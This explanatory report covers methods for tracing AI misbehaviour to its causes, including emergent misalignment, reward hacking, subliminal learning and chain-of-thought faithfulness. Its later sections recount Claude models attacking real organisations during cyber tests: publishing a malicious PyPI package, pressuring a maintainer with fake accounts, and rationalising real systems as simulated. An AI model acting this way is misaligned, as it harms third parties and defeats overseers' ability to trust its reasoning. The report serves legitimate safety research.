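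One reason for such failures is that many documents can teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. They therefore knew which documents had taught each fact. When one document taught a fact, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught it, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The K-FAC refinement's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

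Repetition in the training data also makes it harder to trace a behaviour to individual documents. If a model learns the same thing from 50 documents, deleting any one of them may change nothing, so even a perfect estimate of each document's effect would be close to zero. The effect would show only if the documents were deleted together, as with the backup components inside a network.

Yu and colleagues found a second problem that was easier to fix. The usual loss gives almost no gradient for a token that the model already predicts confidently, even if that token states the fact in question. With p for the token's probability,

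usual gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the gradient of the log-odds. Switching to log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

Influence scores can identify relevant training examples without reliably predicting what removing them will do. Luo and colleagues tested such predictions by retraining four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied whether the models declined to answer unanswerable questions, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence, then deleted 2.5% of the data from one end of the ranking or doubled its weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.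 But when they rewrote the responses in the same examples to encourage or discourage declining, the behaviour changed in the intended direction, and by much more than when they rewrote random examples. The scores therefore helped find examples that developers could edit to change the behaviour, but the tests didn't clearly show that those examples had caused it.

Deletion worked better in *DATE-LM* (2025), where researchers planted false statements that replaced Italy with Canada. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each name and retraining reduced false answers more than removing examples chosen by simpler methods. This was a favourable case, because a few planted examples caused the behaviour.

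### Classifiers and small models

A developer can also run a classifier over the training data to label which examples show the behaviour. The classifier may be a keyword search, a small network or another language model. It can cover far more data than influence functions, but gives only the first of the three findings. It works best when someone already has a hypothesis, as Anthropic's researchers did about the early Claude model that replied in foreign languages.

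Developers can test whether suspect data can cause a behaviour by training small models with and without that data. A positive result shows that this kind of data is enough to produce the behaviour in a small model. The large model may still have learned the behaviour from something else, or may respond differently to the same data.

### Two behaviours that OpenAI traced to rewards

Much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI has published accounts of tracing two odd behaviours to these scores.

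The first case is the flattery that followed an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025. The model also validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists candidate changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' preference for agreeable answers probably amplified the shift.

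The earlier version was less sycophantic, so something in the update was responsible. OpenAI describes a plausible way the ratings could have caused the change, but does not report training a model without them. Separating the effects of just the three named changes would take eight trained versions, one for each combination. None of the tests before launch tracked sycophancy, so they could not help identify the cause.

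The second account, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), has more evidence. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. The word became more frequent in later models. Investigators found that 66.7% of the mentions came from users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of responses. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

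The investigators then compared outputs written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these words. As training continued, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. The investigators also found the words in many of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples. OpenAI thinks that models had written some of these examples after learning the habit, and that training on them reinforced it.

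Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that Nerdy users asked about more fantastical subjects. Together with the rise during training, this makes a strong case that the reward increased the habit. OpenAI has since dropped the reward and filtered the training data. To complete the case, it would still need to show that a model trained after these changes lacks the habit. GPT-5.5 can't serve as this test because it started training before the investigators found the cause. It used the words even more, and OpenAI suppressed them with an instruction in its coding agent.

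### Narrow training with broad effects

The goblins were easy to search for because the same words appeared in the training data and in the answers. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues described a case with no such resemblance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational. A search for insecure code would therefore flag both the dataset that produced the effect and the educational one that did not.

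Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also produced it. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not. When a user asked for ideas for getting money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Its training data covered only car maintenance, so searching that data for bank robbery would have found nothing.

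The rate of misaligned answers varies with how a model is fine-tuned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected 1,344 answers from each of its models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and between 27% and 35% were misaligned. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each dataset was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models was clearly misaligned, in 18% of answers. When the OpenAI researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

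They also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that had become stronger during fine-tuning, then strengthened and weakened each one. The feature with the largest effect responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, which was too little for the behavioural test to detect a problem. They suggest that the model may have learned many kinds of character in pre-training, and that training on bad advice may strengthen one who would also suggest robbing a bank.

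Repairing a model's behaviour reveals little about what caused it. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated its misalignment, but training it on about 120 examples of correct health advice worked almost as well, even though the original fault had nothing to do with health advice.

### Cheating on tests

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a similar effect when models learn to reward hack (get a high score without doing the task). In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although they still cheated.

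*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The model received 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Control models trained on a version of the environment with the loopholes closed, and each condition had five runs. The cheating models became more misaligned in unrelated scenarios, such as one where they could frame a colleague. The control models did not, and neither did models that had been told cheating was acceptable.

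A sentence in the prompt can therefore cause two training records that contain the same cheating to lead to different behaviour. However, Golechha and colleagues, whose work Jose and Stastny discuss, found no measurable benefit from the added sentence. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more prone to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment.

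Reading the training data can even mislead an investigator about the direction of its effect. Jose and Stastny first trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models came to approve of reward hacking when asked. But after learning to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, while cheating models that had not seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An investigator who read the documents would probably have expected them to reduce misalignment.

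### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is even harder to detect. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed anything that was not a correctly formatted number. A student model trained on the filtered lists often came to prefer the same animal.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated this with 10,000 lists per student and a control student trained on lists from an uninstructed teacher. In the most extreme case, a small Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on lists from a teacher instructed to favour him, while the control did so in 0.06%. Some traits moved the other way, and a Ministral model showed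 almost no effect.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's lists from the control's. Given one of each, it would pick the right one 53% of the time, barely better than chance, even though the biased teacher's lists had changed the student.

Later papers differ on how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the paper's experiments, training all the weights made the effect vanish. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained to prefer wolves under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned them in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's own prompt. An investigator who tested only Qwen's prompt would have missed the preference.

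Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA. They also found much weaker transfer between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. Across two model families, 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. The evidence for transfer within one model is solid, but transfer across models may be too weak to matter in most cases.

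Part of the signal may lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only their frequencies. The new lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models but only 5% to 36% in another. A classifier that looks for meaning would find nothing in the original lists or the random ones. A record of which model wrote each training example would be more useful, because it would at least identify the data to remove in a retraining test.

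### Settling a disputed case

Suppose the developer of the budget assistant blames a reward for not interrupting users, and a critic blames documents written by an earlier model. They could take the last version of the assistant saved before either was used and continue training it in four ways. They would replace whatever they removed with neutral material to keep the amount of training equal. The results below are invented.

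| Continued training | Wrong deletions in the budget case |
|---|---|
| With the reward and the documents | 12% |
| Without the reward | 11% |
| Without the documents | 11% |
| Without either | 3% |

Here either suspected cause is nearly enough to produce the behaviour by itself. If the developer had removed only the reward, the small change in the rate would have suggested that the reward wasn't a cause. If removing the reward alone had brought the rate down to 3%, and removing the documents had changed nothing, the developer would have been right that the reward was the cause.

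They would have to train each version several times, because chance affects training. If failure rates vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, five runs of each version give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between two versions. That is enough to detect a fall from 12% to 3%, but not one from 12% to 11%. A fifth version that replaces an equal amount of unrelated data would show whether any change to the training mixture has the same effect.

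Both sides should agree beforehand on the test prompts, including the system prompt, and on how to choose the data to remove. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make.

The developer may be able to afford twenty-five continuations if both suspected causes entered late in training. If the critic blames something in the pre-training data, the developer may have to start each run from an untrained network. The developer could run the comparison on smaller models instead, but the result might not apply to the assistant that deleted the budget.

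## Do an agent's stated reasons show why it acted?

Before an agent acts, it usually produces a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes an answer or a tool call. In the budget case, this might read "v2 is out of date, so I'll delete that one". Many investigations start with this text because most investigators can read it, while few can retrain the model. Some investigations use no other evidence.

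An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the behaviour. The reruns support the sentence about v2, because removing the stale line cut the rate of wrong deletions from 12% to 3%. Usually nobody has done reruns, so the investigator has to guess how far to trust the explanation.

### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it.

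1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint towards another option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models this way in 2025 and found that the models often followed a hint without acknowledging it.

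The count needs a correction for chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions, and the hint appears in its chain of thought for 80 of those 200. The raw rate is 40%. But if the model would have switched to the same option on 30 questions without any hint, the hint caused only about 170 of the switches, and the rate among those could be as high as 47%.

What counts as a mention matters even more. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored reasoning models with two automatic classifiers. A judge built on Claude Sonnet rated 69.7% of the cases faithful, while a combination of keyword patterns and another model rated 82.6% faithful. On hints that tested sycophancy, the gap was 43 percentage points. The models' rankings stayed the same, so a hint test is better for comparing models than for measuring how often a given model's reasoning can be trusted. The models also acknowledged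 some hints in their reasoning but not in their answers, so auditors who see only the answers would miss those acknowledgments.

A mention does not prove influence either, since a model can cite the professor and choose C for some other reason. These tests also involve one question with one known cause, whereas an agent that works for a day makes hundreds of decisions with no planted cause to check its reasoning against. Its reasoning may also cite a belief, such as that a company is fictional. Even if the model reports that belief accurately, the investigator still has to find out why the model formed it and whether it affected what the agent did.

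### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, is a fuller account that covers four incidents.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
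- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its assigned target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abort the task and could not, and then broke into a third party's machine.

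Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve secret data from a fictional organisation. According to the prompts, it had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that it did. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by noze, recounts the company's explanation that Claude had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. Anthropic based this on the models' reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said". It now diagnosed biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified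 their actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

Several explanations could lie behind a statement like "this is a simulated internet".

- Mistake: the model relied on the prompt's false claim and would have stopped if it had concluded that the systems were real.
- Bias: the pull of the task made it read the evidence as a sign of simulation.
- Indifference: it would have acted in the same way whatever it concluded.
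- Concealment: its activations represented the systems as real while its text said otherwise.

The statement alone fits all four.

### Four ways to check a stated reason

Anthropic's investigators combined four methods, each with limits that the company sets out.

Researchers compared the agent's chain of thought with the actions that followed it. A chain of thought doesn't include everything that influences a model, so the absence of a factor is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

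To ask the model follow-up questions, researchers cut the transcript off at some point, inserted a message from a human, such as a question about whether the model was causing real harm, and sampled the reply. The phrasing mattered, and a general question about what was going on often got a different answer from a pointed one about the internet connection. The replies may also have the same biases as the original reasoning.

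The researchers used two tools to read the activations. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in prose, but the descriptions can include made-up details. A template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, but it scores only single words.

The researchers edited a transcript, resampled from the point of the edit, and counted how often the model still took the harmful action. When a replay ran for several turns, another Claude model had to invent the tool results, which may have been unrealistic. The replays also started partway through, so the model may have continued misbehaviour already present in the earlier text.

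Language models did most of the grading, and people could not check every verdict, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates. It also trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is debatable, since the July error came from accepting the stated reasoning as accurate. Of the four methods, only resampling tests a cause by changing it, and it gives the most informative results.

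### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its thirtieth action and continued for more than 1,800 actions. At action 81, it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and would not be acceptable, but then concluded, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated. When security scanners later installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

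The investigators showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its reasoning during the run, the agent clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

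Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something about the run's context changed how it interpreted that evidence. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the fresh instances had to answer a question that nobody asked during the run, and they lacked the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. A reader who trusts that assurance should discount a single contrary sign. If the prior probability of a real connection is 1%, and a certificate is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seeing the certificate raises the probability to only about 4%. Five independent signs of that strength would raise it to 91%, and Mythos 5 saw far more than five. It could still be right to discount them if they were not independent, because a simulation good enough to forge one certificate could forge the other signs. But Mythos 5 never tested this systematically,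 and it went on to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is unlikely to be part of an exercise.

In answers to follow-up questions shortly after it committed to uploading the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible effects on real systems about 88% of the time. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the package went online, even though signs that the internet was real had accumulated.

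An honest assessment of the evidence should have moved the other way, but this doesn't establish that the model was protecting its plan. Its context was filling up with its own statements that the internet was simulated, and the later answers may have repeated them. Twice during the run, the software compacted the context, replacing a long history with a summary. Acknowledgment jumped to about 40% after the second compaction, as one would expect if the summary had dropped much of the earlier argument, but it had fallen after the first.

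The answers also depended on who Mythos 5 was told would read them. When the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not see, it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13%. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. Asked why it was going ahead, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, although it had received no new information.

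### Changing the evidence and watching the action

To test whether the stated belief affected what Mythos 5 did, the investigators edited the transcript at action 58, before the model had done any harm, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. They added details that made the internet look more real or more obviously fake, such as genuine or false certificate information, and let the model continue for five turns.

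At action 67, the realistic details raised the share of replays in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action 58, the model acted outside its sandbox in 74% to 89% of replays, and the edits had no clear effect. In one replay, the model wrote that the package index looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

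This is the strongest evidence that the stated belief influenced the model's actions less than Anthropic had assumed in July. The change greatly altered what the model said about its situation, but its actions stayed almost the same. However, the result is weaker evidence of indifference than it first appears. If the model would stop only when it put the probability of a real target above 50%, evidence that raised its estimate from 5% to 30% would produce many more remarks that the target might be real without changing what the model did. When the investigators asked about real-world impact at the end of the replays, Mythos 5 acknowledged it in only 17% of replays with realistic details and 10% of unedited ones, a difference within the margin of error. That suggests that many of the remarks were weak hedges.

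Mythos 5 acted differently when told unambiguously that the host was real. The investigators added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and was neither an emulated service nor a replica. In these replays, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do so. We would not expect this change if the model were completely indifferent to whether the host was real. The line may have changed the model's assessment of the host, or it may have worked because a sentence that so pointedly rules out a replica reads like a warning to stop.

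Reminding the model to deal only with the hosts, services and accounts that the task explicitly named worked in a similar way, but the effect faded. The investigators inserted this reminder at different distances from the harmful action.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

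Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity influences it more than the instruction does. It found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The pattern could also arise if instructions affect the model less as any text accumulates after them. Inserting three turns of unrelated, harmless work between the reminder and the action would distinguish the two explanations. The line about the live host was in the latest tool output, so its effect might also fade after a few turns.

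The momentum result suggests that Mythos 5 may have continued because it had already started. Mythos 5 never wrote this in its chain of thought, where it gave reasons for thinking the internet was simulated.

### Signs of an unspoken doubt

Readings of Mythos 5's activations are relevant to whether it was concealing something. Its text referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder descriptions suggested that something was real. At a test checkout page, for example, the text referred to a simulated payment service, but the description mentioned a real one. The template lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and at 8.2% in comparable text.

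Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak. The lens difference is small, and the 19% would be more informative if compared with how often the same tool reports "real" when a model describes a system that really is simulated. The descriptions also mentioned rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers that denied any harm. But a model writing an argument for continuing will produce activations about arguing for continuing, whether or not it is sincere. The investigators found no evidence that Mythos 5 explicitly represented its own reasoning as dishonest.

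### Stated reasons that passed the test

Opus 4.7 gave a different reason, and its actions followed that reason more closely. In its chain of thought, it acknowledged that the website and its users were real, but it treated the company as part of the exercise because the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional target's name. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation.

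Evidence against the model's belief about authorisation reduced the attacks, and evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, as expected if that belief mattered. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when a registration record showed that the business was several years old. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read the site without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the share to zero.

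So the stated reason helped predict what would stop the model, though it was a poor justification. Opus 4.7 questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of the replays. On average it estimated a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, which should have been more than enough to make it check. When the investigators asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. The question was leading, so the concession is not good evidence of what the model had represented during the attack.

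The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether its internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was a sealed replica. It labelled 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a fresh instance. In replays of this period, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias whenever the investigators asked.

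The agent may have stopped by luck, although its decision looks creditable in the transcript. In replays from the point where it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the investigators made the company look fictitious, so stopping did depend on evidence that the target was real. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the agent would have even odds of stopping within about 120 actions. But if the same factors kept it going in every stretch, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

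The investigators also wrote sentences into the start of this model's reasoning. A neutral sentence raised the rate of backing off to 14%, one saying that the systems were real raised it to 100%, and one saying that they were simulated reduced it to zero. The text of the reasoning therefore clearly affected what the model did. But the original reasoning is not a full explanation, because something else had led the model to write "replica". When the investigators offered the model a way to end the task without penalty, it took the offer in every replay within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that the lack of an acceptable way to give up contributed to the model's behavior.

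The early Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated or questioned its authorisation, and in 87% of its reasoning passages it described the hosts as part of the exercise. Anthropic has assessed this run less thoroughly and has not resampled it.

### A similar case at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 also attacked real people during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

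In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this run in simulation. They paused it just before the code submission and had the software write its usual summary of the work so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Some copies of the model continued the task, while others answered questions about it.

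After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the heading was clearly much better at preventing attacks than the facts had been.

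These results favour indifference more than the PyPI replays do, because here the model's answers acknowledged harm, not just the possibility of it. The evidence is still incomplete, because the copy that answered the question was not the copy that attacked, and the question directed attention to harm. Across the models tested, the chain of thought discussed harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs. A model may make the right judgment when asked but never make it while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

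The same mismatch between answers and actions appeared in six of seven models, including two from OpenAI. The result depended partly on wording, and when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models. Mythos 5 differed more from other models in Anthropic's own replays. It began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

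The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in Mythos 5's reasoning, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one error, the model inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so the pattern is evidence of bias rather than carelessness. It does not show that the task created the bias, because a strong prior belief could also have skewed the errors.

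Both studies of the AISI case were run in cooperation, and Anthropic's September assessment concerns its own product. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents but seems to have published no findings on them by early November 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the Risk Report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November study of AI-assisted research is separate from the investigation.

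### Looking for the origin in training

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It first built 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to justify bypassing a limit, ran each five times per model, and had a model score the bias from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while most older models scored between 4.5 and 6. Its immediate predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored about 2.4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2. Mythos 5 therefore did worse than its predecessor but no worse than the older models, so these results don't explain why its incident was the most severe.

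The investigators then looked for biased reasoning during reinforcement learning. They found mild forms, such as a model deciding that it could break a rule because the tests would not check for violations. In Mythos 5, the share of episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. They also searched more narrowly for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused because the environment was simulated. These occurred in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, mostly in computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and reasoned, correctly, that it was in a sandbox anyway. These acts also became rarer as training went on.

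If the rewards had directly encouraged this reasoning, it should have become more common, so the falling rates are evidence against that explanation. Reinforcement learning could still have contributed indirectly. Models trained on insecure code or bad car advice picked up misconduct that their training data did not contain, and a count of matching episodes would miss a similar side effect. The counts also predict later behaviour poorly. Late in training, Opus 5 excused reckless acts in this way slightly more often than Mythos 5 did in the same kinds of task, but it scored much better in the 12 scenarios.

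The best evidence comes from comparing Anthropic's training runs for two versions of Mythos 5. One run included early alignment environments, which were tasks with a legitimate obstacle where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other run left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now considers leaving out the environments a mistake.

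A later experiment started from a checkpoint partway through reinforcement learning, with an average bias score of about 5.2. Further training with a larger set of alignment environments lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This shows that the extra training reduces biased reasoning in the simulated scenarios, but not what caused that reasoning. Training can remove a fault that came from somewhere else. For example, training on correct health advice repaired a model that had learned misconduct from code.

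Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models push past the limits of their sandbox more than others, but it has not confirmed this. In simulated coding tasks that no model could finish within the limits, Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70% and Mythos 5.1 in none. To test the idea, the investigators used a variant of Opus 4.8 that they had trained to reward hack. In a simplified imitation of the July attack on Hugging Face, this variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models, including Mythos 5, attacked in any.

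The variant shows that training in reward hacking can be enough to produce such an attack, at least in a simulation with deliberately easy exploits. But Mythos 5 scored zero on the same test that the variant failed, so the result does little to explain the PyPI incident. A direct test would be to train Mythos 5 from an earlier checkpoint, several times with the exploitable tasks and several times with repaired versions, and replay the incident with each resulting model.

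### When the stated belief is true

Newer models do better in simulated versions of the incidents, but their reasoning makes the improvement hard to interpret. In a capture-the-flag scenario whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only when they described the environment as simulated in their reasoning. That description was correct in these tests, but in July it was a false excuse.

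A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In November, Anthropic reported on about 1,700 scenarios with deliberately flawed sandboxes. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the four newest models misused what they found outside the sandbox in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The newest models also mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers could not say whether the newer models' caution came from training or from suspecting a test.

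### An experiment to separate the explanations

The recorded PyPI run avoids part of this problem because its tool outputs came from the real internet. Researchers could replay it from action 67, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, and vary three things independently.

- Exit: half the replays say that the model may end the task without penalty if the environment is faulty.
- Belief: half have a sentence in the reasoning saying that the servers are real, and the others have a neutral sentence of the same length.
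- History: half keep the model's own earlier turns, and the others replace them with a neutral summary of the same facts, without its arguments.

They would count the uploads in each replay and, on separate copies, ask how likely the servers are to be real. The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Effect of the exit on the stated probability | Effect of the "real" sentence on the attack | Effect of the neutral summary on the attack |
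|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | None | Stops it | Little |
| Bias created by the task | Raises it | Stops it, unless the model argues its way back | Little |
| Indifference | None | None | Little |
| Momentum | None | Stops it briefly | Reduces it sharply |

With 100 replays of each of the eight combinations, each factor can be tested by comparing 400 replays with the other 400. At a base rate of 45%, that is enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. More than one explanation may hold, and then there would be an effect in several columns. The continuations should be short, because after a few turns the tool results would have to be simulated too.

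To test further for concealment, researchers could repeat the earlier experiment with the reward for even numbers, but change "real" to "simulated" where the autoencoder's description says the network is real. If the model's answers to private notes changed more after this edit than after a random one, the hidden signal would be more than noise.

Giving Mythos 5 the option to abandon the task is the most revealing of the three changes, because it has no bearing on whether a certificate is genuine. If the model then judged the same certificates to be real more often, the need to finish the task must have been distorting its judgment.

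## What can an auditor conclude when no cause is found?

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in its worst incident, but it still drew conclusions about what its models had done, how newer models compare, and which of its monitors would have stopped the attacks. Only one of the four kinds of claim that audits commonly make is about the cause.

| Claim | Example from the lost budget | Evidence | Does it need a cause? |
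|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The assistant deleted budget_v2 after opening the note | The trajectory and a copy of the folder | No |
| Why it happened | The stale line made the deletion more likely | Reruns with and without the line | Yes |
| How often it will recur | The assistant deletes the wrong file in about 12% of such runs | Reruns, or records of use | Not if future use resembles the tested cases |
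| Whether the remedy works | Adding file dates cuts the wrong deletions | Reruns with and without the dates | Not for cases like those tested |

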